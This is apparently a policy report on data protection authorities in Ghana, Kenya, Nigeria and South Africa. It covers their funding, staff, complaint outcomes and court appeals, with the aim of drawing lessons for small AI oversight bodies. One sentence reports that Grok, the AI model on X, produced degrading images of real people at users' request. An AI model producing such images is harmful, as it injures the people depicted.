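# What data protection authorities in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa show about staffing AI oversight bodies

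## What do data protection authorities do, and how can we tell whether one exercises real oversight?

A data protection authority is a public body that enforces the law on how organisations collect, use and share personal data. The authorities in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa have little money and few specialists, yet they have to supervise their own governments, local businesses and some of the world's largest technology companies. Governments outside the major powers that want to supervise artificial intelligence face a similar problem. Their AI oversight bodies (public agencies that supervise AI systems or the firms behind them) will mostly be small, and will have to deal with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nearly all of these companies have their headquarters in other countries. The four authorities' record of what they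 have managed to do, and to which organisations, is evidence of what such a body can expect.

Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This broad definition covers names and identity numbers, but also photographs, a phone's location history and the contacts stored on it. The data subject is the person the data describe. The data controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, such as a hospital, a ministry or a lender that copies its borrowers' phone contacts. Controllers must use data lawfully and for a stated purpose, collect no more than they need, and let people see and correct the data held about them. The data protection authority is responsible for enforcing these duties.

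### One complaint, from filing to penalty

On 6 October 2021 James Ndungo, a former client of Regus Kenya, complained to Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (the Kenyan office) about spam from the company, which rents out shared offices in Nairobi. The case went through most of the stages that Kenyan law provides. The dates below come mainly from MZIZI Africa's *Regus Kenya Limited vs. Office of Data Protection Commissioner & James Ndungo*, a summary in a database of African data protection rulings.

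Under Kenya's *Data Protection (Complaints Handling Procedure and Enforcement) Regulations* (2022), which took effect three months after Ndungo filed, a person can complain free of charge, whether orally, by email or anonymously. Staff check whether the matter falls under the Act and then notify the company, which has 21 days to respond. The notification to Regus was dated 27 October 2022, more than a year after the complaint. Regus did not answer it, according to the office's account in The Star's *Digital credit provider fined Sh5m for personal data breach* (2023).

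If a company does not respond, the commissioner decides the case without it. The office can also summon witnesses, question them on oath, demand documents and, with a court warrant, search premises. An investigation ends in a determination, a written decision that sets out the evidence, the reasons and the remedy. The remedy may be compensation for the complainant or an enforcement notice, which is a binding order to correct the breach within a set time.

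Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner issued Regus an enforcement notice on 16 February 2023. On 11 April, after seeing no compliance, it issued a penalty notice for five million Kenyan shillings, just under 40,000 US dollars. It could not have imposed a larger penalty, because the Data Protection Act caps penalties at five million shillings or, for a business, one per cent of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. The High Court of Kenya explained this cap in *Mulla Pride Limited v Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* (2025).

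Regus replied that it had learned of the enforcement notice only on the day of the penalty, and that it already let clients opt out of messages. It asked the office for a review, lost, and appealed. On 30 September 2025 the High Court held that the notices were lawful but halved the fine because it found the maximum excessive for a first offender.

A complaint about spam took almost four years to end in a fine of 2.5 million shillings. The Act allows ninety days to investigate and conclude a complaint. Regus argued that the office had lost its jurisdiction by missing that limit, but the court let the notices stand. In *Mulla Pride*, a case about a digital lender, however, the office told the High Court that it had not handled an earlier batch of complaints because they fell outside the ninety days. A judgment fixes what the company owes, but the regulations leave the office to recover the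 money.

### The four authorities

Ghana has the oldest law of the four, the *Data Protection Act, 2012*, which created the Data Protection Commission to monitor compliance, investigate complaints and keep a register of data controllers. The Act came into force on 16 October 2012, according to the commission's *Who We Are*, but the commission took longer to start work. Albert Antwi-Boasiako's *Implementation of Data Protection Legislation in Ghana* dates its board to November 2012 and its online registration portal to the middle of 2015. Shortly before the commission's official launch in November 2014, Graphic Online's *Govt sets up Data Processing Commission to protect personal records* described it as still setting up its operations.

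The Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA) created South Africa's Information Regulator (the South African regulator). According to its *2026/2027 Annual Performance Plan*, its first members took office after their appointment in December 2016. It enforces both POPIA and the Promotion of Access to Information Act (PAIA), under which people can demand records from public and private bodies. It answers to the National Assembly.

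The Kenyan office began work in November 2020, a year after the 2019 Act came into force. It registers data controllers, audits them, decides complaints and can open investigations on its own initiative. Its remit includes public bodies.

Nigeria's Data Protection Act (2023) created the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (the Nigerian commission), which inherited the staff, contracts and pending cases of the earlier Nigeria Data Protection Bureau. The Nigerian commission registers the more important data controllers, licenses private firms to provide compliance services, investigates violations and imposes penalties.

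### What they can and cannot teach an AI oversight body

The first similarity is in the mandate, since each authority received a new statute about technology and had to work out its meaning with few precedents. In 2024/25, five years after Kenya's Act came into force, the Kenyan office was still producing guidance on basic matters such as biometric data, children's data and the public sector, according to its annual report (reprinted in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*). The chair of the South African regulator, Pansy Tlakula, welcomes more litigation, partly because the courts have settled so little of POPIA, but she worries about what the cases will cost.

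The regulator also struggles to match private-sector pay. Tlakula calls it a "training ground" for the country's privacy experts because private employers hire away the people it has trained in the overlap of law and technology. An agency that needs people who can test AI models will compete for them with even richer employers.

Like AI oversight bodies, data protection authorities must also deal with companies based abroad. Kenyan and Nigerian law both cover foreign companies that process the data of people inside the country, but this legal claim does not give the authorities an office to visit or a bank account to attach. An AI oversight body will be in the same position with most frontier developers. The two fields have also begun to overlap. South Africa's Information Regulator counts the output of Grok, the AI model on the social network X, among its new challenges. Early in 2026, Grok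 produced degrading images of real people at users' request.

The comparison is much weaker on technical judgement. A data protection authority judges how an organisation handles data, including whether it had consent and told people what it was doing. The evidence is usually a document, a log or a message on the complainant's phone. A frontier AI supervisor may need to know what a model can do, which requires model evaluation, or structured testing for dangerous abilities or unsafe behaviour. This testing requires access to the model, computing power and rare skills, which staff don't practise when they handle disputes over marketing messages.

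Complaints are also less useful for overseeing AI. People who get spam know it, but they can't tell when a model has acquired a dangerous ability, and the first victims may appear only after release. Remedies are more limited too, because a company can take down a photograph but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The four authorities' records are therefore useful mostly for studying how a small agency finds money, keeps staff, gets its decisions upheld in court and obtains answers from companies abroad. Even on these questions, the records cannot prove what caused an agency's results, because the four countries also differ in their courts, their politics and the age of their laws. A design that accompanied good results in one country is worth investigating, but it may not have caused them.

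### The five-step test

In the rest of this report, an authority exercises real oversight if it learns of problems, obtains the facts, makes findings, imposes penalties that survive appeal and are paid, and changes the conduct of those it regulates.

Authorities learn of problems from complainants, from organisations that report their own breaches, and from inquiries they open themselves. Complaints take little effort to collect and can be very informative, but they reveal only the harms that somebody notices. The Star reported that the Kenyan office received close to 150 complaints about one digital lender, Whitepath, whose apps allegedly read people's phone contacts and sent those contacts unwanted messages.

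An authority's powers in practice first differ from its powers on paper when it tries to obtain facts. In 2022 the Kenyan office (ODPC) told 40 digital lenders, all under the same statute, to submit documents for a compliance audit. By the deadline 18 had done so and 22 had not replied, according to ODPC's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner Issues a Penalty Notice Against Oppo* (2022).

A finding is a reasoned decision that an organisation did or did not break the law, so dismissals count too. If an authority upheld every complaint, we would have little reason to trust any of its decisions.

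Consequences need the most care, because announcing a fine is easy. The Kenyan office issued its first penalty notice, for five million shillings, in December 2022. The company, trading as Oppo Kenya, had used a complainant's photograph on Instagram without consent and then failed to comply with an enforcement notice. The High Court dismissed the company's challenge in July 2023 because it had not exhausted its other remedies, as MZIZI Africa (2023) recounts. Mulla Pride's challenge to a penalty of 2.975 million shillings failed in July 2025 on a related ground, because the lender had filed a constitutional petition instead of the ordinary appeal the Act provides for. Both penalties survived these challenges, but the judgments rested on procedure rather than on whether the office had been right about the data.

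Metropolis Star Lab, a company, succeeded in its appeal against a privacy determination. In June 2025 the High Court quashed the determination because the office had not shared its investigation reports or used alternative dispute resolution, such as mediation, before deciding. The case went back to the office, according to MZIZI Africa, and the complainant had to start again. CM Advocates' *Legal Boundaries of Data Commissioner's Enforcement Powers* (2025) interprets the ruling as making fair procedure a condition of everything else the office does. The test of real oversight should include surviving an appeal because a determination remains open to challenge in court until the time for appeal has run out.

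A change in an organisation's conduct matters most and is the hardest to observe. When the ODPC fined Oppo, it also announced that Aga Khan Hospital, under an enforcement notice since October, was "demonstrating compliance". That may well be true, but it is the office's own claim. A later inspection, a fall in similar complaints or a visible change to a product would be better evidence. An organisation that obeys an enforcement notice may never be fined, which should count as a success for the authority, whereas a rich company may pay a fine and carry on as before.

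### Three kinds of target

A single score for each authority would be misleading, because the difficulty of every step depends on whom the authority is overseeing. The test therefore applies separately to its oversight of small domestic firms, the state and foreign technology companies.

Local courts can reach a small domestic firm's premises, directors and money. When an authority investigates the state, it may be investigating the people who fund it or appoint its head. The law also often exempts state bodies from some duties. Nigeria's Act, for example, lifts many duties from public bodies engaged in criminal investigation or national security. Foreign technology companies keep their engineers, records and assets elsewhere, often in several places. The title page of the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) shows that the companies sued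 over Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises, included entities in the United States, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands.

Oppo and Regus are international brands, but the office penalised businesses trading in Kenya, so neither penalty shows that it can act against a head office abroad. An authority might pass all five steps against lenders in its own capital, but get only as far as findings against a ministry and never obtain the facts from a platform on another continent.

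### Why counts of activity fail the test

A hypothetical authority reports 8,000 registered data controllers, 60 awareness events and 950 complaints "resolved" out of 1,000 in its annual report. Its case files show how those 950 complaints ended. In 500, the complainant stopped answering letters. Staff referred another 250 to the agencies responsible for them. In 140, the firm apologised and the complainant accepted. The authority ruled on the remaining 60 and upheld 40. It fined ten firms, all of them small lenders. Three won on appeal, and three of the other seven paid.

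The resolution rate is 95 per cent, but three complaints in a thousand led to a fine that was paid. Some of the 140 apologies may have led to real change, which a follow-up inspection could establish. The registration and event counts show only that 8,000 organisations completed a form and that the authority held events. Every headline figure could be just as high if the authority had never investigated a ministry or a foreign platform.

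Real authorities can close complaints in the same ways. Kenya's complaints regulations let the office discontinue a case when the complainant stops communicating, refer it elsewhere, or help the parties settle. In 2024/25 the Kenyan office received 2,071 complaints and reported 1,988 as investigated and resolved, but it issued 101 determinations, about one for every twenty complaints resolved. Some of the others may have ended in good settlements, but we can't tell how many from the total.

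The office's figures for sanctions are inconsistent. The text of the annual report in the Office of the Auditor-General's volume lists 53 enforcement notices and 7 penalty notices for the year, but its performance table lists 16 enforcement notices and 20 penalty notices. The 20 may be a running total, since allAfrica's *Kenya: ODPC Issues 184 Compensation Orders to Data Protection Complainants* reports the same number for all penalty notices up to January 2026. Both sets of figures count notices sent, but the test is how many of those penalties survived appeal and were paid.

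## How much money and how many staff do the four authorities have?

Kenya's and South Africa's data protection authorities each have roughly seven or eight million US dollars a year, or about 12 or 13 cents per inhabitant. Nigeria's commission has announced its revenue, but the sources used here don't include its budget. They include neither figure for Ghana.

The South African rows below come from the Information Regulator's plan for 2026/27. The Kenyan row comes from the accounts for the year to June 2025, which the Office of the Auditor-General audited. The dollar amounts are rough and assume 17 rand or 129 Kenyan shillings to the dollar, and populations of 63 million in South Africa and 55 million in Kenya. A dash means the sources used here lack the figure, although the authority may have published it elsewhere.

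| Authority and year | Budget | Source of funds | Staff in post | Approved posts | Budget per million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2026/27 (plan) | R140.3 million ($8.3 million) | Government grant | – | – | R2.2 million ($131,000) |
| South Africa, data protection programme only | R22.4 million ($1.3 million) | Government grant | – | – | R0.35 million ($21,000) |
| Kenya, 2024/25 (audited) | KSh 860.3 million ($6.7 million) | 94% treasury grant, 6% own fees | about 80–130 (estimate) | – | KSh 15.6 million ($121,000) |
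| Nigeria | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ghana | – | – | – | – | – |

Ghana's commission may have very little money, but without its accounts we can only guess whether that is why it enforced little.

The South African and Kenyan totals cover different years. In 2024/25, the year of Kenya's accounts, South Africa's regulator spent R108.6 million, a little over six million dollars at the same exchange rate. Its allocation rose by 22 per cent in 2025/26 and by another 3.4 per cent for 2026/27. Kenya's treasury grant fell from KSh 857 million in 2023/24 to KSh 810.3 million in 2024/25.

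South Africa's regulator also enforces two laws. It allots R22.4 million directly to data protection and R16.3 million to access to information. The other R101.7 million pays for administration and public education, which serve both. If we divide that shared spending in the same ratio, data protection gets about R81 million, or eight cents per inhabitant. By this estimate, Kenya spends about 1.5 times as much per person on data protection as South Africa, a much richer country.

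The *Information Regulator* page on vulekamali, South Africa's public budget portal, gives projected expenditure of R271.48 million for 2025/26, exactly twice the regulator's own figure of R135.74 million. The page's total counts the same money twice, because it adds the R135.74 million grant from national government to the regulator's spending of the same amount.

### What the money buys

South Africa's regulator plans to spend 77 per cent of its 2026/27 budget on pay. The share is higher in its data protection programme, which handles complaints, compliance checks and data breach reports for the whole country. Pay accounts for R21.4 million of that programme's budget, leaving R946,000 (about $56,000) for everything else.

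The R946,000 excludes some enforcement costs, because legal and computing services are budgeted under administration, which has R82.9 million. The regulator's overall 2025/26 budget on vulekamali includes R3.96 million for legal services, R3.8 million for computer services and R791,000 for training. These are small sums for a body whose decisions companies and government departments challenge in court. In its plan, the regulator warns that budget constraints could leave it unable to bring or defend cases effectively, and lists settling cases as one response.

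South Africa's regulator has not always managed to spend its full budget. In 2024/25 it used only a quarter of its equipment budget, R385,000, yet its latest plan lists inadequate computing infrastructure as a weakness. It also lacks an automated case management system, a call centre and regional offices.

Kenya's office divides its money very differently, with 24 per cent of its 2024/25 budget, or KSh 204.8 million, going on pay. That is about $1.6 million, a quarter of what South Africa's regulator plans to spend on pay. The largest running cost after pay was advertising, printing and awareness campaigns, at KSh 149.3 million. The office spent KSh 47.2 million on compliance and inspection, KSh 42.1 million on investigations and enforcement, and KSh 24.7 million on legal expenses. It also spent KSh 59 million on furniture and fittings that year, when it opened three regional offices.

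Kenya counts investigators' salaries under pay, so these lines understate what it spends on enforcement. Even without salaries, the investigations line is worth about six times the R946,000 in South Africa's data protection programme, although the two may not cover the same things.

Publicity still took a large share, and the government gave the office a further KSh 42 million for awareness work in a supplementary budget during the year. Such campaigns can help an authority learn of problems, because people who know their rights are more likely to complain, but they don't help it get documents from a company that ignores its letters.

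### How many people, and who leaves

Kenya's auditor found that the office employed two people with disabilities, "approximately two percent" of its workforce. If the auditor rounded to the nearest whole percent, the office had between 80 and 133 employees. It also trained 73 staff in computer policy and security that year, which is consistent with this range. Dividing the pay bill by 80 to 133 employees gives an average cost of 12,000 to 20,000 dollars each, including pension contributions.

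The office recruited 12 permanent staff in 2024/25, a substantial addition for its size. Kenya's Public Service Commission approved a revised staffing structure for the office, but we do not know how many posts it contains, so we cannot calculate a vacancy rate.

Some of the office's leaders have technical training. The deputy commissioner for complaints and investigations has a degree in computer science and is a certified information systems auditor. The deputy for compliance has a master's degree in business information technology and a certificate in privacy engineering. It is unclear how much technical skill the office has below that level.

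The auditor gave the accounts a clean opinion but found two breaches of the law. The office employed fewer people with disabilities than the legal minimum of five per cent, and it had not set up the climate change unit that the law requires. The opinion covers only the financial statements, and the management's narrative calls for more caution. Management reports that no court case involved the office during the year, but the performance table a few pages earlier shows 89 litigation matters.

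The plan of South Africa's regulator lists "Critical vacancies are filled" among its strengths, but its listed weaknesses include inadequate human resources, low morale, a failure to retain employees and an approved structure that it has not fully implemented. The plan gives no numbers for any of these, so we know that posts are empty but not how many.

In the annual report for the year to March 2025, Tlakula reports high turnover in the data protection, access-to-information and computing divisions, which do the specialised work. She blames private-sector pay for the departures. That year the regulator paid R486,000 for unused leave to people who had resigned.

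Since then its pay budget has risen 29 per cent, from R81.5 million in 2024/25 to R105.1 million in 2025/26. The increase could have paid for higher salaries, more posts or both. The 2026/27 plan still lists retention as a weakness, which suggests that the increase had not solved the problem, but annual turnover rates would be much better evidence.

The regulator's budget has grown, but its target for handling complex data protection complaints is below its past performance. It completed 66 per cent of them on time in 2024/25, and its target for 2026/27 is 50 per cent. Possible explanations include staff losses, a heavier caseload or a wish to set targets it can be sure of meeting.

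Kenya's office also names staff retention as one of its major risks, because industry wants the same experts. It has set up a pension scheme and asked the treasury to approve car loans and mortgages for employees. The two authorities report the same problem in different labour markets, but both have an interest in larger pay budgets, and neither gives figures on where its former employees went. Not every departure is a loss to the country, since an investigator who joins a bank's compliance department may well prevent breaches there, but the authority has to train a replacement while its cases wait.

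### Who pays, and when the money arrives

South Africa's regulator depends entirely on the state for money, and the government grant is the only income on its 2025/26 budget page. It became a separate public entity in March 2024, after years as a branch of the justice department, but it still relies on that department for some systems. It lists delays in this separation as a threat because they slow its purchasing and could compromise its independence. It intends to finalise a new funding model by March 2027, and its ideas include donor money and charges for its services.

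In Kenya the treasury grant passes through the ministry responsible for information technology, so the office depends for this money on a public body that it supervises. The grant for the financial year that began on 1 July 2024 arrived in twelve payments, roughly one a month. The first came on 14 August and the last, of KSh 78 million, on 30 June 2025, the final day of the year. The two payments in June made up 19 per cent of the grant.

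The commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, reports that late releases of funds affected the timing of the office's work, but the office still spent its full budget. Its operating account held only KSh 27.2 million at the end of 30 June, which suggests that the office paid out most of the last payment on the day it arrived. Money this late is easier to spend on bills and equipment than on an investigation, which needs staff and travel throughout the year.

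Almost all the money the office raises itself comes from registration fees. Data controllers and the firms that process data for them paid KSh 55.9 million in these fees in 2024/25, up from KSh 34.3 million the year before. The approved budget let the office move KSh 50 million into operations in each of the two years, and it carries any surplus forward. A rise in registrations therefore gives the office more to spend only if the government agrees to a larger transfer.

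Fines brought in KSh 754,454, or about 5,800 dollars. That is 15 per cent of a single maximum penalty, and the accounts for the previous year show no income from fines. The figure is weak evidence about compensation, which companies owe to complainants, and some penalties may have been under appeal. But it is the best evidence so far on whether penalty notices lead to payment, and it indicates that very few did that year. Fines also cannot fund the office, whose budget is more than a thousand times this amount.

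The authorities may also get money from outside donors. Unnamed donors gave Kenya's office KSh 6.1 million towards celebrating International Data Privacy Day. In June 2026 the Nigerian commission launched a two-year programme with support from Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, after the two settled a case about Nigerian users' data. One of the programme's aims is to strengthen "institutional capacity", according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). If any of the money goes to the commission itself, the commission will be taking funds from a company it may need to investigate again.

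### Nigeria's 16.2 billion naira

Early in 2026 Vincent Olatunji, the head of the Nigerian commission, announced that data protection in Nigeria was now worth 16.2 billion naira, or about 11.6 million dollars at the rate of 1,400 naira to the dollar in BudgIT's *Our dear 2026 FG Proposed Budget* (2026). If that were the commission's income, it would have considerably more money than its counterparts in Kenya and South Africa.

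The ₦16.2 billion figure is an estimate of the size of Nigeria's data protection industry. *Data protection ecosystem worth ₦16.2b, generated ₦5.2b in compliance revenue* (Ekpeke, 2026) distinguishes it from the ₦5.2 billion in compliance revenue. The headline of a February report, allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), presented the whole ₦16.2 billion as revenue that the federal government had generated.

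The same confusion affects earlier years. TheCable's *NDPC targets N13.8bn revenue from data protection in 2025* reported 12 billion naira for 2024 and a projected 13.8 billion for 2025 as revenue. But in the same article, Olatunji tied the projection to the number of licensed compliance firms, the private businesses that audit and advise data controllers. The fees these firms charge are their own income, so the commission cannot use them to pay investigators.

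The amount that reached the state is smaller. Akintaro (2026) reported in *NDPC says Nigeria’s data protection industry now worth N16.2 billion* that regulatory fees and sanctions had contributed more than 5.2 billion naira (about 3.7 million dollars) to federal revenue. This appears to be a running total since the 2023 Act rather than one year's revenue.

Other announcements give lower totals. In September 2025 Olatunji put registration fees alone at more than 1.5 million dollars, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Generated $1.5m From Data Protection in Two Years* (2025). Technology Times quotes him as saying that revenue was over 1.4 billion naira, or a million dollars, at a time when the commission had registered fewer controllers. The totals probably differ because they cover different dates and kinds of payment, but only the commission's accounts could confirm this.

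Even the 5.2 billion naira is a poor guide to what the commission can spend. Olatunji described registration fees as revenue to the government, and he has said that the commission was not designed to generate revenue. Whether the commission keeps a share of the fees is important, partly because a regulator that depends on fees has a reason to favour whatever produces them. The commission's budget would show how much money it has, and the obvious place to look for it is the appropriation acts, Nigeria's annual budget laws.

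The employment figures can be misread in a similar way, because they count jobs in the compliance industry and don't show how many investigators the commission employs. *Nigeria created over 27,000 jobs in data compliance sector* (Ogundapo, 2026) reports the commission's latest count and a target of 500,000.

### A richer regulator in the same country

Nigeria's telecommunications regulator, the Nigerian Communications Commission, has a much larger budget than the data protection commission, which comes under the same ministry. For 2026 the House of Representatives approved 124.44 billion naira (about 89 million dollars) for the regulator's recurrent costs, according to BusinessDay's *Reps approve N479.5bn NCC budget for 2026*. This includes 38.53 billion naira for salaries and wages and almost 30 billion for other personnel costs.

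The telecommunications regulator's salaries line alone, at about 27.5 million dollars, is more than twice the estimated size of Nigeria's data protection industry and nearly double the combined budgets of the Kenyan and South African authorities. The regulator has a much wider job, including managing radio spectrum and checking the quality of mobile networks, so its budget doesn't show how much data protection should cost. But the two Nigerian commissions may want to hire some of the same engineers and lawyers. If a government placed AI oversight inside an existing regulator, its choice of regulator would greatly affect the money and staff available at the start.

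## What did Kenya achieve by deciding individual complaints?

Kenya's data protection office gives people a free way to get a ruling, and sometimes money, when a company misuses their data. By January 2026 it had received more than 9,000 complaints and ordered compensation 184 times. Its published totals don't show how most of the complaints ended. The High Court overturned several of its decisions because the procedure was unfair. Almost all the known rulings and penalties are against private firms rather than the state.

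### One commissioner, one term

The Data Protection Act gives the office's powers to a single commissioner instead of a board. The Public Service Commission, which recruits public officials, runs an open competition and makes a recommendation. The president then nominates a candidate and the National Assembly votes. The commissioner can serve only one six-year term, and so doesn't need to please the president to keep the job.

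Immaculate Kassait, Kenya's first data commissioner, took office on 16 November 2020. She had previously run voter education at the electoral commission. In August 2026 the Public Service Commission advertised for her successor. According to allAfrica, applicants needed ten years' experience, a master's degree, and a degree in data science, law, information technology or a related field. The Public Service Commission received 152 applications and shortlisted 13 people for interview.

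In November, allAfrica reported, President William Ruto nominated Lydia Chelagat Sitienei, who had been legal director at the Communications Authority, the telecommunications regulator. Parliament had approved her by 2 December, according to allAfrica, but she had not yet taken office, and Kassait's six-year term had ended about two weeks earlier. Even a short vacancy can matter in an office with one decision-maker and a ninety-day limit on every complaint. The office already spends far more on publicity than on investigations. Sitienei has promised tougher enforcement and large awareness campaigns, according to Kihaki's *Data Commissioner nominee pledges tougher privacy enforcement, proposes camera-free church zones*.

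The commissioner can issue determinations, compensation orders, enforcement notices and penalty notices. An enforcement notice must allow at least 21 days to correct the breach. Anyone who ignores one without a reasonable excuse commits a crime and can be fined up to five million shillings, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. Compensation goes to the complainant, and penalties go to the commissioner's office.

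Penalties are capped at one per cent of turnover or five million shillings, whichever is lower, so the largest companies face the smallest maximum penalties relative to their turnover. A shop with a turnover of 20 million shillings can owe at most 200,000, or about $1,550. A bank with a turnover of 20 billion can owe at most five million, or about $39,000, which is 0.025 per cent of its turnover. In *Mulla Pride*, the case about a digital lender, the office told the High Court of Kenya that a business must prove its turnover to benefit from the one per cent limit.

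### How 9,061 complaints ended

Kassait announced the office's totals since the 2019 Act in January 2026, and allAfrica reported them.

| Outcome | Number | Share of 9,061 complaints | One for every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinations | 357 | 3.9% | 25 complaints |
| Compensation orders | 184 | 2.0% | 49 complaints |
| Enforcement notices | 134 | 1.5% | 68 complaints |
| Settlements through alternative dispute resolution | 84 | 0.9% | 108 complaints |
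| Penalty notices | 20 | 0.2% | 453 complaints |

These shares only approximate a complainant's chances, because the office sometimes decides several complaints together, and one complaint can lead to a determination, a compensation order and an enforcement notice. Some complaints were still open in January. Even with generous allowances for all this, penalties would still be very rare.

The office's own measure of success is much more favourable. It resolved 6,516 of the 6,817 complaints it received in its first five years, or 96 per cent, according to Gichana (2025), in *Kenya’s Plan to Tighten Data Protection Compliance Unveiled in ODPC’s 2025–2029 Strategy*. But the table lists only 441 determinations and settlements, including some from after those five years. That is about 7 per cent of the number resolved, so most of the "resolved" complaints must have ended in some other way.

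Some complaints probably ended at the first check. Kassait told Capital FM, in an interview carried by allAfrica, that staff first assess whether a complaint falls within the office's mandate. One group of complainants went to court after the commissioner refused to admit their case. The High Court of Kenya held in *Application E202 of 2023* (2024) that they needed the court's permission before seeking judicial review.

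Other complaints ran out of time, as the first batch against Mulla Pride did. Others may have ended because the complainant stopped replying or another agency took over. Some companies may have stopped sending messages as soon as the office wrote to them, which would be a quick success for little work. The office could clear up what happened by publishing how many complaints ended in each way.

### Why the yearly figures need care

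The office's annual report for 2024/25, reprinted by the Office of the Auditor-General, gives 53 enforcement notices and 7 penalty notices in its text but 16 and 20 in its performance table.

If the January 2026 total is right, the 20 penalty notices cannot all belong to that year, because the total includes the penalties against Oppo in 2022 and Regus and Mulla Pride in 2023. The 7 in the text is more plausible. Either 53 or 16 enforcement notices could fit within the overall total of 134, so we can't tell whether enforcement rose or fell that year.

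The table is a poor guide to performance because the office's target was to issue 100 per cent of its enforcement and penalty notices, a target it would have met however many it issued.

Kassait also claims in the report's introduction that the office resolved all its complaints, but 83 were still under investigation. None of this suggests bad faith, but comparisons between years should start from the individual decisions.

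### How the office's decisions fared in court

Anyone subject to the commissioner's decision can appeal to the High Court. In 2025 a petitioner named Arunda argued that the office should not have the power to decide complaints and award compensation, because only a court could do that. The High Court disagreed. According to Oraro's *High Court Affirms Extent of ODPC’s Powers and Jurisdiction*, it held that the office makes administrative findings under the court's supervision, and that people should normally use the complaints process before going to court.

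The office's power to decide complaints is therefore secure, but many of its individual decisions have been vulnerable to challenge. The table covers nine challenges, drawn mainly from MZIZI Africa's summaries and from judgments such as the High Court of Kenya's *Gichuhi & 2 others v Data Protection Commissioner* (2023).

| Case | Judgment | Result for the office | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
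| Gichuhi | May 2023 | Lost | It decided after the ninety-day limit |
| Oppo | July 2023 | Penalty stood | The company had not exhausted its other remedies |
| Miguel Ventures | May 2024 | Lost | It allowed 14 days for a reply instead of 21 |
| Credit Watch | November 2024 | Won | The lender had used people's data without consent |
| Metropolis Star Lab | June 2025 | Lost | It did not share its reports or try mediation |
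| Premier Credit | June 2025 | Lost | It did not give the lender a fair hearing |
| Wananchi Group | 2025 | Lost | The company was entitled to keep the data |
| Mulla Pride | July 2025 | Penalty stood | The lender filed a petition instead of an appeal |
| Regus | September 2025 | Notices stood, fine halved | The maximum was excessive for a first offence |

The office lost five of the nine cases, four of them over procedure. These results can't be taken as its general failure rate, because companies choose which decisions to challenge. The list is also incomplete, since the office counted 89 litigation matters in 2024/25 alone.

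In *Gichuhi*, two partners in a law firm complained on 20 July 2022 that a former employee had shared confidential client files. The office dismissed their complaint 170 days later, on 6 January 2023, and blamed the partners for supplying evidence slowly. The High Court of Kenya ruled that the office has its own powers to gather evidence, that it cannot extend its 90-day deadline, and that any decision made after the deadline was void. The judge ordered a fresh investigation and gave the office 30 days to finish it.

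The Regus judgment supports a more lenient reading, since it left the notices in force even though the office had taken far longer than ninety days. Until a higher court settles the question, a company with a late decision against it has good reason to appeal. The strict reading also harms complainants, who can lose a favourable ruling because of a delay they did not cause.

A small error undid the office's decision against Miguel Ventures. Nancy Mugo complained on 9 October 2023 that the company had posted pictures of her on social media without her consent. The office took 37 days to notify the company and then gave it 14 days to reply. The company didn't reply, and the office ruled against it on 6 January 2024, 89 days after the complaint. According to MZIZI Africa, the court quashed the ruling because the regulations allow 21 days for a reply, and it ordered a new hearing. The office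 gained almost nothing from the shorter deadline, since the full 21 days would have ended on 6 December, a month before it ruled.

Premier Credit also complained of a 14-day deadline in a case from late 2023, so the office may have used the shorter period routinely. The office had ordered the lender to pay KSh 700,000 over persistent promotional messages, and had issued the determination and the enforcement notice on the same day. The lender argued that independent sales agents had sent the messages. According to MZIZI Africa, the court set the award aside because the office had not put formal charges to the lender or given it a fair hearing.

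An office can avoid mistakes of this kind cheaply, with a standard letter and a checklist. In 2024/25 the Kenyan office wrote guidelines for managing complaints and a procedure for tracking evidence. Most of the rulings that the court overturned predate these documents, so it is too early to tell whether the documents have helped.

The office's record in appeals on the substance of the law is better, though mixed. Credit Watch, a lender, contacted three people whom a borrower had listed, without asking them, as guarantors or emergency contacts. The office awarded each of them KSh 300,000. Credit Watch appealed, arguing that the borrower was responsible for getting their consent and that the office had no basis for the awards. According to MZIZI Africa, the court dismissed the appeal as having no merit. It has also dismissed at least one other lender's appeal in a dispute over consent.

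The office lost on the merits against Wananchi Group. It had ordered the company to delete a customer's data and pay compensation, but the customer had not returned the company's equipment. According to MZIZI Africa, the court held that the contract was still running and that the company could keep the data.

### Compensation, and whether anyone paid

The office ordered more than KSh 30 million (about $233,000) in compensation in 2025, according to *Ferdinand Omanyala Among Those Awarded Millions Over Privacy Breaches* (Olage, 2026). That is about 40 times what it collected in fines in 2024/25, so a customer's complaint is now a bigger financial risk to a Kenyan company than a fine.

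Awards ranged from KSh 50,000 to KSh 900,000, or roughly $390 to $7,000. The largest went to Philip Bolo, who kept getting calls and texts from the lender Platinum Credit after asking it to stop. The lender blamed fraudsters posing as its staff, but the office found enough evidence to link the messages to the lender. Richard Wafula got KSh 750,000 from a hotel that advertised itself with his wedding photographs. The sprinter Ferdinand Omanyala asked for KSh 10 million from a marketing company that had used his image. He got only KSh 500,000, partly because the company had apologised and taken the image down.

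Compensation has advantages as a remedy. The money goes to the person whose data the company misused, and the prospect of an award encourages others to complain. An award can also exceed the largest possible penalty: a business with a turnover of 30 million shillings can owe no more than 300,000 in a penalty notice, but a single complainant may win three times that.

However, the amounts are hard to predict. Vincent Muema got KSh 50,000 when a roofing company used his image on social media without consent, a fifteenth of Wafula's award for a similar wrong. Wafula's larger award may partly reflect that a wedding is more private than most occasions. But companies have complained in court that they cannot see how the office sets its figures. Kassait says that when setting penalties, the office considers repeat offences, the seriousness of the breach, the number of people affected and any steps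 to put things right.

A more serious weakness is that an award covers only the person who complained. Whitepath, the lender that had already drawn close to 150 complaints, had to pay KSh 450,000 in 2025 for repeatedly contacting a woman about a colleague's debt. Platinum Credit lost at least two cases in 2025. The second was over marketing to Samuel Kamau. TechTrendsKE's *Platinum Credit Ordered to Pay KSh 400,000 for Privacy Breach* reports that the office also recommended prosecuting the company's directors in that case because the company had given investigators false information.

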